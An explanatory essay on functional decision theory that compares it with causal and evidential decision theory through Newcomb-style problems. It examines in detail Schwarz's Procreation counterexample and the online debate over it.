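# The procreation problem and other counterexamples to functional decision theory

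## How functional decision theory chooses

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a philosophical theory of rational choice, which concerns what a person should do given what she wants and what she believes about the world. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to two older theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). In ordinary life the three nearly always recommend the same act. Their recommendations differ in problems where someone has predicted the agent's choice, or where someone else reasons just as the agent does. The main argument for FDT rests on such problems, and critics have also drawn their counterexamples from them.

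### The three theories

According to all three theories, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number for how good the agent considers it. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, as in the cases below, a ticket with one chance in ten of winning $50 has an expected utility of 5. The theories disagree because "the probability of this outcome if I do that" can mean more than one thing.

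According to EDT, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. She treats the act as evidence about what else is true. According to CDT, she should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, giving no weight to good news that the act does not help bring about. According to FDT, she should choose the output of her decision procedure that would give the best results if the procedure had that output wherever it runs. Here, a decision procedure is the function from situations to choices that an agent computes when she decides.

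Write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome, *u* for utility, *x* for whatever the agent has observed, and F for her decision procedure. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility of *a* is then:

EDT: U(a) = Σ P(o | x, a) · u(o)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(o | x, do(act = a)) · u(o)

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · u(o)

Each sum runs over all the possible outcomes, and the formulas differ only in the probability term. EDT uses an ordinary conditional probability. The "do" in the CDT formula comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To evaluate it, the agent sets her act to *a* in her model of the world, recomputes everything causally downstream of the act, and leaves the rest unchanged. FDT applies Pearl's operation to the output of F instead of to the act. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) put it this way: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."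 The agent sets the output of F and recomputes whatever depends on it, which includes her own act but may include other things too.

A second difference is how the formulas treat the observation *x*. The formulas for EDT and CDT condition on *x*, which the agent takes as given. In the formula for FDT, *x* appears inside F, as the input to the procedure. This is why an FDT agent will sometimes turn down money it can see.

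The three formulas give the same number whenever the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice. He put the million in box B if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. His past forecasts were right 99% of the time. Nothing she does now will change what is in the box.

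EDT recommends taking one box. Given that the agent takes one box, the probability that box B is full is 0.99, so the expected value of one-boxing is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she takes both, the probability is 0.01, so the expected value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

CDT, by contrast, holds that the act does not affect the contents of box B, so the agent uses the same probability *p* that the box is full whichever act it considers. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so CDT recommends it. A predictor can follow this reasoning too, so CDT agents usually find box B empty.

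An FDT agent supposes that her decision procedure outputs "one box". Under this supposition her act changes to match, and so does the forecast, because the predictor made it by working out what her procedure would output. The probability of a full box is therefore 0.99 if the procedure outputs "one box" and 0.01 if it outputs "two boxes". The expected payoffs are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. This reasoning doesn't require a signal that travels back in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that an FDT agent doesn't believe in one.

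FDT and EDT can agree even on the numbers, but they choose differently in the smoking lesion problem. Smoking is harmless in this imaginary world. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer 99% of the time, while people without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If only people with the lesion smoke, the EDT calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem ($990,000 for refraining, $11,000 for smoking), so an EDT agent refrains, even though refraining does not prevent cancer. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion does not depend on a prediction of anyone's choice, so an FDT agent who supposes that her procedure has a different output has no reason to suppose that her chance of having the lesion is different.

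Yudkowsky and Soares do not much like this example, since it works only if the agent doesn't know her own desires, and they use it mainly because it is established in the literature. It does show how FDT differs from CDT and EDT. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) distinguishes the theories by which non-causal correlations matter to a choice. None matter under CDT, all matter under EDT, and only some matter under FDT.

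### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each. If the first displays 7336, one can be fairly sure that the second does too. The displays match because both calculators compute the same sum, not because the first caused the second to display that number.

They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two systems when both compute the same function and both would behave differently if that function had a different output. Correlation alone is not enough. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if it had displayed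 something else.

The relation can also be imperfect. A cosmic ray might corrupt one calculator's display, so the other display is a good but fallible guide to it. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the predictor in Newcomb's problem this way. He has a mental model of the agent's decision procedure that is accurate enough to be right 99 times in 100, and his forecast and her act are related like the displays of two calculators working out the same sum.

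The twin prisoner's dilemma uses a real duplicate of the agent in place of a model. Two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting always adds $1,000. An FDT agent cooperates because she sees herself as deciding what both of them do.

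A decision procedure is a function, so if it outputs "one box" on a certain input, it does so of mathematical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. Yet to compare her options, the FDT agent must suppose that her procedure gives at least one output that it does not give. Philosophers call such a supposition a counterpossible. It is hard to say what else would be different if, for example, 6288 + 1048 were 7337.

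Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they leave this open. Their formula works only if the agent already has a map of what depends on the output of her procedure, and they describe drawing such a map from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They regard the difficulty as technical, since people do manage to think about how others would have predicted them had they been disposed to act differently. Soares and Levinstein make the same admission and add that in the cases they discuss it is clear enough which things would vary together. Critics doubt that such a map can be drawn at all, but most of the counterexamples to FDT take the map as given and are aimed at the resulting advice.

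### When both boxes are transparent

In the transparent version of the problem, the agent can see inside both boxes. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind upon seeing that both boxes are full. The agent sees two full boxes and must decide whether to take both or only box B.

CDT and EDT recommend that she take both boxes. She knows that box B holds $1,000,000, so taking it alone yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,001,000. EDT favoured one box in the original problem, but an agent who can already see the million learns nothing more about it from her own choice.

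FDT does not switch. The agent's observation determines her procedure's input, "both full", and she compares the possible outputs for that input. But she does not hold fixed that the box is full while she compares them.

Suppose the output is "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and fills the box, and she collects $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 he errs and leaves it empty. The empty box is a different input to her procedure. If *q* is the probability that she takes both boxes when she sees it, this branch adds 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 to her expected payoff. The total is $990,000 plus *q* × $10.

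Suppose instead that the output for "both full" is "two boxes". With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and fills the box anyway, and she gets $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 she finds it empty and gets $1,000 if she takes both. Her expected payoff is $10,010 plus *q* × $990. An agent in front of an empty box has no reason to leave the $1,000, so *q* should be 1, which gives expected payoffs of $990,010 for "one box" and $11,000 for "two boxes". "One box" has the higher expected payoff for any value of *q*, so FDT recommends it.

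So the agent takes the million and leaves the thousand, even though she can see both and could take both without losing the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares know that this sounds odd. They reply that someone inclined to take both boxes on seeing them full has only a 1 in 100 chance of seeing them full. A defender of CDT can agree that this is true but will deny that it bears on the choice of someone who is already looking at a full box. Much of the remaining dispute over FDT is this same disagreement with higher stakes.

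### How the dispute began

Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, rather than in a philosophy department. FDT grew out of two earlier proposals that circulated mostly online: Wei Dai's "updateless decision theory" of 2009 and Yudkowsky's own "timeless decision theory" of 2010. The academic philosophers David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham had also explored related views, on which the rational act is, in one way or another, the act that a well-chosen disposition would produce. Soares wrote a shorter companion paper with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein, which *The Journal of Philosophy* published after peer review as Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

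A philosophy journal sent the longer paper to the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, who recommended heavy revision and resubmission, but the editors rejected it. In 2018 Schwarz published his report, an unusual step for a referee. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that the paper left central notions unexplained and misdescribed rival theories, and, separately, that FDT is wrong. He thinks its advice is already "insane" in the twin prisoner's dilemma and the problem with transparent boxes, and he adds his own cases about a blackmailer and a man deciding whether to have children.

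MacAskill, a moral philosopher, followed in September 2019 with a post on LessWrong, the online forum where FDT has most of its supporters. He wrote it because academic decision theorists had said little about the theory in public, and he mentions Schwarz as the exception. The post contains the bomb-in-the-box case, which has since become the most quoted objection to FDT.

The two camps have not moved much closer. A more recent essay, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, puts the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT at zero. An earlier version counted one, Levinstein, but was corrected because Levinstein does not accept it either. This is one critic's count, and it doesn't show that FDT is wrong, but nobody seems to have replied with a list of academics who accept it.

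### What a counterexample can do

A theory of rational choice claims that in every decision problem, the rational act is the one that scores highest by a certain formula. A critic can refute the theory with a single problem, by showing that the theory recommends a particular act there and that this act is plainly irrational.

A defender of FDT has to deny either that the theory recommends the act or that the act is irrational. FDT leaves unusual room for the first response because its recommendation depends heavily on what one assumes varies with the decision procedure's output. A critic therefore has to show the calculation and state its assumptions. If the defender accepts the calculation but denies that the act is irrational, the critic usually has nothing further to offer except the judgment that nobody should do it.

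In a lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Nozick describes testing an intuitive verdict about a particular case by looking for an acceptable general principle that yields it and also gives the right results in other cases. If the search fails, perhaps the verdict is mistaken and should be given up, or perhaps one was not clever enough to find the principle. A clash between a theory and an intuitive verdict does not by itself settle which to reject, and anyone who finds the arguments for FDT strong enough may reasonably reject the intuition.

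Newcomb's problem is a reason to be wary of trusting an answer because it feels obvious. Nozick put the problem to a large number of friends and students. Almost everyone thought the answer was perfectly clear, but they split almost evenly over what it was, and many thought the other half were being silly. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) quotes his report and adds that after Martin Gardner presented the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, his readers' letters favoured taking one box by 5 to 2.

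Professional philosophers lean the other way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, and 31% towards taking one. The gap is far wider among decision theorists, at 73% to 21% according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, though only 48 of them answered. This may reflect expertise, or it may reflect selection, if people who find CDT natural are more likely to study decision theory. The figures don't help distinguish between these explanations.

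In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that many of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supports taking one box when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz finds this advice insane, but these students did not consider it a counterexample to functional decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that intuitions about these cases depend on how the cases are described. In their example, Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 once they arrive. Many people say she should pay, even though she is already safe by then. Yet the case has the same structure as the transparent boxes. In both, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 if and only if he expects her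 to give up $1,000 after she has it. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

This is a good point, but it proves less than they want. They concede that the hitchhiker's choice has moral overtones, since she would be betraying a person who saved her life. Someone who cares about keeping her word loses more than $1,000 by breaking it, so the two problems no longer have the same utilities. Schwarz wonders how much of the case for FDT depends on measuring utility only in money or years in prison, when real people also care about integrity and each other.

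Another response is to distrust only the intuitions about fantastic cases. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) blames fifty-seven years without a consensus on the failure to think about Newcomb's problem in concrete terms. He describes versions that someone could stage, in which the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is only moderately accurate, and argues that one should clearly take both boxes in them. He thinks a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the agent's thoughts. The agent then cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation, so Neal holds that even CDT recommends taking one box. If he is right, some people who disagreed about Newcomb's problem were picturing different versions of it.

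Defenders of FDT cannot dismiss the method of cases on these grounds, because they use it too. Soares and Levinstein argue against CDT and EDT with examples on which they expect intuitions to agree, because they consider such examples better evidence than Newcomb's problem. The same standard applies to the examples against FDT. Schwarz acknowledges the limits of his own verdict on the blackmail case: "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises." To persuade anyone on the other side, a critic needs a case in which even a convinced one-boxer would hesitate to follow FDT.

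## The procreation problem and what each theory recommends

Schwarz's attempt at such a case, which he calls Procreation, is about a man deciding whether to have a child. The man knows for certain that having a child would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be childless and happy than have a child and be miserable, but he values existing so highly that he would prefer even the miserable life to never having existed. Schwarz thinks the man should stay childless, but argues that FDT recommends having the child.

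The misery is the man's own, net of any joy the child would bring him. Schwarz leaves out the child's welfare and any duties to other people, so all that matters is whether the man exists and how well his life goes. The man knows that he exists, so he can be sure that his father had a child, whatever theory his father followed.

### The argument

Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

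1. The man prefers a happy life to a miserable one, and a miserable life to no life at all.
2. Having a child would make him miserable, and staying childless would leave him happy.
3. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.
4. So if FDT recommended staying childless, there is a significant probability that the man would never have existed.
5. So it would be better for the man if FDT recommended having a child.
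6. FDT recommends whatever it would be best for FDT to recommend.
7. So FDT recommends that he have a child.
8. But it would be irrational for him to have a child.
9. So FDT is false.

Schwarz states the argument explicitly up to FDT's recommendation. He leaves the last two lines implicit and adds only that FDT agents in this situation have a much worse life than CDT agents.

Line 6 is a fair summary of the theory, but the inference to line 5 is too quick. A significant probability of never existing is bad, but if FDT recommended staying childless, the man would also have some chance of a happy life, which is what he wants most. Whether the trade is worth it depends on how large the probabilities are and how deep the misery is, and Schwarz gives no figures for either. When a commenter told him in 2022 that he had misapplied the theory, he replied that he was willing to be corrected but would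 need to see FDT properly applied, not "some hand-wavy remarks about entanglement". His request is reasonable, and the calculation is short.

### When FDT recommends having a child

Let *h* be the value of the happy life, *m* the value of the miserable one, and 0 the value of never existing, so that *h* > *m* > 0. Let *p* be the man's chance of existing if FDT outputs "procreate" for this choice, and *q* his chance if it outputs "do not".

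The man has observed that he exists, but he does not hold this fixed while he compares the possible outputs, just as the FDT agent in front of the transparent boxes does not hold fixed that box B is full. If the output is "procreate", he exists with probability *p*, and if he exists he has a child and is miserable. If the output is "do not", he exists with probability *q*, and if he exists he is happy. So:

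U(procreate) = p · m

U(do not) = q · h

FDT recommends having the child only if *pm* is greater than *qh*, which means *p* must exceed *q* by a larger factor than *h* exceeds *m*.

In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn, who defends FDT on LessWrong, values the happy life at $1,000,000 and the miserable one at $100,000, with *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.01. Having the child then has an expected value of $99,000, compared with $10,000 for staying childless. FDT therefore recommends having the child, and Heighn accepts this as the right advice.

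The 0.99 looks like the accuracy of Newcomb's predictor, but there is no predictor here, and nothing in the story supplies the number. It has to come from what the man believes about his father. Let *r* be his credence that his father's choice mirrors his own, meaning that his father faced the same choice and ran the same procedure on it. Let *s* be the chance that his father had a child anyway if the choices do not mirror each other. Then:

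p = r + (1 − r)s

q = (1 − r)s

If the output is "procreate", the man exists if his father mirrored him, or if his father did not mirror him but had a child anyway. If the output is "do not", he exists only in the second case. The difference between *p* and *q* is always *r*, so Heighn's figures imply that the man is 98% sure his father mirrored him.

With *s* = 0.5 and the same values for the two lives, the results are:

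| r | p | q | Value of "procreate" | Value of "do not" | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | $99,000 | $10,000 | having a child |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | $95,000 | $50,000 | having a child |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | $90,000 | $100,000 | staying childless |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | $75,000 | $250,000 | staying childless |

FDT recommends having children only if *r* is above about 0.82. A man who is 80% sure that his father was in the same position and followed FDT surely has "reason to believe" it, but FDT still recommends that he stay childless. Schwarz's wording of the case therefore doesn't determine what FDT recommends.

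Some rearranging shows where the threshold comes from. FDT recommends the child exactly when

r · m > (1 − r) · s · (h − m).

The left side is what he gains from the output "procreate" if his father mirrors him, since he then has a miserable life instead of none. The right side is what he loses from the same output if his father would have had a child regardless, since he then has a miserable life instead of a happy one.

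So *s* matters as well as *r*, and its size depends on what the man is unsure about. He may doubt that his father faced the same choice. Perhaps his father expected to enjoy having children, in which case he quite likely had them whatever theory he followed. Then *s* is high, and as it approaches 1 the threshold for *r* rises to 0.9. If the man is sure about the choice and doubts only that his father followed FDT, *s* is close to 0, because a father who followed CDT or EDT would have stayed childless, for reasons given below. At *s* = 0.01, any *r* above about 0.08 is enough. FDT would then recommend that a man make himself miserable because of a one-in-ten chance that his father followed FDT, which is much stranger than the version with 98%.

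FDT's advice also depends on how miserable a child would make the man. With *s* still at 0.5, if a child would halve the value of his life, FDT recommends having one whenever *r* is above a third, but that advice is less shocking. If a child would reduce the value of his life to a hundredth, *r* has to exceed 0.98. A critic who adds misery to make the advice look worse therefore also has to make the man more certain about his father. Schwarz has to stipulate that the man values even a miserable existence, because if the misery made life worse than never existing, *m* would be negative and FDT would never recommend the child.

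None of this answers the objection, because a critic can choose the numbers. Schwarz makes this point about his blackmail case, where FDT's advice also depends on how reliable the other party is. He argues that the objection stands as long as some possible version of the case yields the bad advice. Yudkowsky and Soares have little basis for objecting that the result depends on the numbers, since they discuss a blackmail problem of their own in which a higher error rate reverses FDT's recommendation.

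The value of *r* should be the man's credence before he takes his own existence into account. Schwarz notes in passing that if FDT recommends having children, the man's existence is some evidence that his father followed FDT in the same situation. With *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, this evidence raises the man's credence from 90% to about 95%. But the formula should still use 90%, because under FDT he cannot treat his existence as settled when he compares outputs, and so cannot use it to revise *r* either. When FDT instead recommends staying childless, as it does at *r* = 0.8, a man who follows it can conclude from his existence that his father's choice did not mirror his. This is not paradoxical, since his chance of existing was still 10%. Schwarz has said that he meant all his cases to allow such mismatches.

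### Why CDT and EDT recommend staying childless

The man cannot affect whether his father had a child, so if he follows CDT, his beliefs about his father's reasoning do not affect his decision. He compares a miserable life worth $100,000 with a happy life worth $1,000,000, and he stays childless.

EDT gives the same advice, which may seem surprising given its advice in the original Newcomb's problem. If the man has a child, it becomes likelier that his father reasoned as he does, but his choice is no longer evidence about anything he cares about. He knows that he exists, so the probability that he exists is 1 whichever act he considers, and the comparison is again between $100,000 and $1,000,000. He would get the same result even if he forgot to take his existence into account, since only someone who exists can choose either act.

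As Schwarz remarks, CDT and EDT both handle the case without paradox. They also leave their followers better off, at least among people who exist to make the choice. By Heighn's figures, a man who follows either theory has a life worth $900,000 more than that of a man who follows FDT. The blogger omnizoid, who debated the case with Heighn over several posts, puts it more bluntly in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*: "Heighn's agents are miserable, mine aren't!" Heighn replies that the comparison is unfair because only the son who follows FDT shares a theory with his father.

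Many people take one box in the original Newcomb's problem for the reason EDT gives, which is that doing so is good evidence that the box is full. They can refuse to have the child without inconsistency. Procreation is a problem only for people whose reasons for taking one box still apply when the outcome is already known.

### What the father's choice adds

Those people have already accepted a similar sacrifice with the transparent boxes, but a much smaller one. Someone who leaves the $1,000 behind gives up about 0.1% of the money in front of her, while the man in Procreation gives up 90% of the value of his life.

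Schwarz introduces the case just after conceding that FDT agents do better than CDT agents in one sense, because they tend to face better choices. For example, blackmailers are less likely to target people known to follow FDT. He thinks it reasonable to count such benefits as long as they result from the agent's own dispositions. The question is then which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to maximize its lifetime utility. For the transparent boxes, the engineer should choose a rule that takes one box, because the predictor studies the agent and fills the box accordingly.

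An engineer building the man in Procreation would have no such reason to make him follow FDT. His father did not try to predict what he would do, so a son firmly disposed to stay childless would have been just as likely to exist, and he would be happy. FDT recommends having the child only because, when the man considers staying childless, he has to suppose that FDT recommends it. On that supposition, everyone who follows FDT in the same situation stays childless, including his father. So FDT gives weight to the effects of other people following the theory, as well as the effects of the agent's own disposition to follow it. An engineer designing the whole family might well want fathers who have children, but the man is not choosing for his father.

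Schwarz asks elsewhere in the post why FDT needs such a sweeping supposition. The agent could suppose only that he is the kind of person who chooses a certain act, which is an ordinary possibility rather than a counterpossible. This would change little in the case of the transparent boxes, since the predictor would still have responded to the kind of person the agent is. But it would reverse FDT's advice in Procreation, because a man can easily be the kind of person who stays childless even though his father was not.

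An older thought experiment makes the difference clearer. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, which HonoredB posted on LessWrong in 2011, a god called Prometheus looks through blueprints of possible people. He creates only those he expects will take one box when they could take two, each containing $100. Existence is also at stake here, but Prometheus inspects each person's own blueprint, so being disposed to take one box does help someone get created. A commenter suggested that the parents might instead have made a similar decision themselves, which is very close to the case Schwarz later described.

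Procreation has no predictor, so some popular arguments for taking one box don't apply to it. The one-boxers in Schwarz's class argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar idea to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. They argue that a CDT agent would eagerly bind herself to taking one box before the predictor makes his forecast, but would refuse to bind herself to not smoking before the cancer spreads, because that would not improve her chance of survival. They conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to the decision. By this test, Procreation belongs with the smoking lesion. The man could not have bound himself before his father chose, because he did not exist yet, and binding himself later would only have guaranteed his misery.

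The usual appeal to results does not support FDT here either. Among people who had faced the transparent boxes, followers of FDT would be richer on average, but among people who had faced Procreation, they would be miserable and followers of CDT would be happy. Schwarz says he cannot see even a meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. To find one, a defender of FDT would have to count the people who never came to exist.

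A defender of FDT can still appeal to the twin prisoner's dilemma. No one makes a prediction in that case, and one twin's binding herself to cooperate would not affect the other, yet FDT still recommends cooperating. The father and son in Procreation are like twins a generation apart, except that the son already knows what his father did. Someone who would cooperate with her twin, and who would also leave the $1,000 behind when she can see that both boxes are full, has accepted both of the ideas that Procreation combines. She needs a special reason to reject the combination. She may have one if the father and son faced different choices. It is hard to see how their choices could have been the same, since the father needed a reason of his own to accept a miserable life.

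## Whether a choice can put one's own existence at stake

In January 2019, a commenter called artifax argued under Schwarz's post that no FDT agent could ever face the procreation case. If the father accepted a miserable life for the same reason his son does, he had a child because his own father also followed FDT and he would not otherwise have existed. The grandfather's choice then needs the same explanation, and so on back through the generations. But the line must begin with a man who had no such reason. He would have stayed childless, since a child would only have made him miserable, and none of his supposed descendants would exist. Artifax concluded that nobody choosing a decision theory needs to worry about the case.

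In October 2022 another commenter, whom Schwarz addresses as James, reached a similar conclusion without appealing to ancestors before the father. James argued that the son has a reason to have a child, since his existence seems to depend on it, but nothing in the story gives the father a similar reason, so the father should have stayed childless. Because the father did have a child, his choice must have differed in some way from the son's. Any such difference would break the link between the two choices, and there would then be no reason for FDT to recommend having a child.

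Schwarz replied that he had claimed only that the son has reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and people can have good reason to believe things that are false. This answers the charge that the case is impossible. It also stops the regress, because every man in a long line could have the same evidence about his father and draw the same conclusion, and the first man would be mistaken.

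Still, the belief might not survive much thought. A son who knows how FDT works and that his father was first in the line can see that, under FDT, his father had no reason to have a child. He should conclude that his father followed some other theory or made a mistake. His credence that his father mirrored him (the *r* of the earlier formula) should then be close to zero, so under FDT he should stay childless.

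How much this matters depends on what one thinks a decision theory is for. The essay *coherent care* distinguishes an "advice" stance from a "design" stance. Someone who takes the advice stance asks what a person with certain beliefs and options should do, even if nobody who follows the theory could end up in that position. Someone who takes the design stance puts an agent into the problem, works out what happens, and disregards mistakes in situations that could never arise. The essay favours the design stance, though it allows that an agent's failure to fit into a problem sometimes reflects badly on the agent. It also calls for problems to be "calibrated", meaning that the agent's expectations match what happens.

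Schwarz's reply to James makes sense on the advice stance. To persuade someone who takes the design stance, he would need a version of Procreation that FDT agents could really face while holding mostly true beliefs about their fathers.

### A line of fathers and sons

Such a version exists, but it requires that the men not know something. It involves a line of men who all follow FDT. The first man exists whatever anyone decides, and each later man exists only if the man before him had a child. As before, each man values a happy life without a child at $1,000,000, a miserable life with one at $100,000, and never existing at $0.

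If each man knows his place in the line, their procedures receive different inputs, such as "I am third" and "I am fourth". When the fourth man supposes that his procedure outputs "do not" for the input "fourth", its output for "third" doesn't change, and neither does his father's choice. No man's existence depends on his own output, so each compares $1,000,000 with $100,000 and stays childless. The line ends with the first man unless he has a son by mistake, in which case the son stays childless and is happy. In this version artifax and James are right, and FDT never recommends having a child.

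The calculation assumes that one can change the procedure's output for one input and hold its other outputs fixed. Schwarz questions this assumption in his referee report. He asks whether, given FDT's outputs for two different problems, we may suppose that its output for the first is different while its output for the second stays the same. If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. The question is awkward here because the third and fourth men's problems differ only by a number, and it is hard to imagine any reasoning on which one of them should have a child and the other should not.

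Now suppose that no man can tell his place in the line, not even the first. They all have the same input, so they all give the same output. If it is "do not", the first man is happy and nobody else exists. If it is "procreate", every man in the line is miserable, and the line continues until some outside event ends it after N men have faced the choice. Which output is better depends on what each man cares about.

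A man who wants the most total value across the line compares N × $100,000 with $1,000,000. He has a child if N is more than ten.

The threshold is the same for a man who cares only about his own life but might be any of the N possible men. If the output is "procreate", he is certain to exist and be miserable, which is worth $100,000. If the output is "do not", he exists only if he is the first man, a 1 in N chance, so this output is worth $1,000,000 ÷ N. The two are equal when N is 10. This agrees with the formula for a single father and son, where a man was sure to exist unless his father mirrored him and FDT recommended a child only if *r* was above 0.9, because nine men in a line of ten have a father who mirrors them.

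A man who wants the people who exist to have good lives on average will stay childless, no matter how long the family line would be. So will a man who cares only about himself and takes his own existence as given.

With twenty men in the line, the case is coherent. If they all have children, nineteen of the twenty had a father who faced the same choice and reasoned in the same way, so each is right to be 95% confident that his own father did. The regress argument fails because the first man does not know he is the first, so he has a child for the same reason as everyone else. But the case depends on his ignorance, because if he could tell that nobody came before him, he would stay childless and there would be no line.

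The case does not need perfect reasoners either. Suppose that each man has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what FDT recommends, and that no outside event ends the line. If FDT recommends having a child, an average of 100 men will exist, the last of whom slips and stays childless. Their lives are worth $109,000 each on average, or $10.9 million in total. If FDT recommends staying childless, the expected number of men is about 1.01, and the total is about $1 million. An FDT agent who maximizes the expected total therefore has a child, although this leaves nearly every man in the line much worse off than the first man could have been.

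### "You already exist"

A simpler objection is that the man in Procreation already exists, so he doesn't need to do anything to secure his existence. It came up in October 2022 under *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, where Heighn proposes a variant called Procreation*, in which the father followed the same decision procedure as the son, whatever it is. Heighn argues that FDT does better than CDT in this variant, because a son who follows FDT will have a child and live miserably, while a son who follows CDT will almost certainly never exist.

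A commenter answered, "This doesn't seem right: you already exist!" The son may be unsure how many "branches" of reality contain him, but he cannot be unsure whether this instance of him exists. To show that FDT does better, Heighn would have to argue that people should care how many branches they exist in. The commenter suspected that this is just a matter of preference, which would make it unclear what it means for one decision theory to beat another.

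Heighn replied that if the son exists and always decides as his father did, then he will have a child and is not a follower of CDT, which leaves him little to decide. Artifax had found a similar problem in 2019. If the match between father and son is perfect, a son who knows that he exists can prove both that he should have a child and that he shouldn't. But this problem comes from the perfect match. Heighn's own figures include a 1% chance that the son exists even if the output is "do not", and a son in that position has a real decision to make.

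Heighn's other answer is that the son's decision procedure runs at least once, in his father, and its output then determines whether it runs a second time, in the son himself. On this view, the question "Should I procreate?" is a little misleading, because the person asking it may not exist.

This comes close to conceding the commenter's point, since the output now determines how many times the procedure runs. If the number of runs is what matters, the father's run should count too. If the output is "do not", there is one happy man, whose life is worth $1,000,000. If it is "procreate", there are two miserable men, whose lives are worth $200,000 in total. Having the child looks better only to someone who cares about the son's run and not the father's. A selfish son does care in this way, but he also knows that he is the son and that his run is taking place. FDT reaches its recommendation by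 having him disregard this knowledge.

The commenter relied on a distinction from *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a short post about reasoning from the probabilities an agent had before observing anything. In "all-upside" cases, such reasoning makes the agent better off in the situation she is actually in. In "mixed-upside" cases, it benefits other possible selves, whom she no longer believes to be real, and whether it is worthwhile depends on those prior probabilities. The post's example of a mixed-upside case is counterfactual mugging. A predictor asks the agent for money after a coin lands one way. If the coin had landed the other way, he would have paid her a larger sum, provided he expected her to pay when asked.

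Procreation is mixed-upside at best. If a man's father did not mirror him, he makes himself miserable by procreating and gains nothing. The gain goes to a possible version of him whose father did mirror him. FDT counts that version's existence as a gain because FDT lets the man's existence vary with the output of his decision function, but a man who takes his existence as given sees no gain for anyone.

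Omnizoid pressed the objection with a harsher example, in which a creator who predicts people almost perfectly makes only those who will cut off their own legs. Living with legs is better than living without them, which is better than never existing. Heighn accepts that an FDT agent would cut off her legs. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid finds this absurd, because a person who exists has no chance of not existing, whatever she does. Heighn answers that the person's decision procedure also runs in the creator's head while the creator decides whether to make her, and that if its output there is to keep her legs, the creator will not make her.

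A commenter suggested that the two of them really disagree about whether a person can be mistaken about her own existence. Someone who might be a figure in the creator's simulation can't assume that she exists in the real world, so if she wants to exist there, she has a reason to cut off her legs. She would have no such reason if she were certain that she was real. When a reader passed on a defender's suggestion that a person's choice might determine whether he is real or merely hypothetical, Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical.

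Even if this argument works in the case of the creator, it doesn't help FDT in Procreation, because nobody simulates the son. At most, he has good reason to wonder which man in the line he is, as in the version where nobody knows his place. He still has no reason to doubt that he exists.

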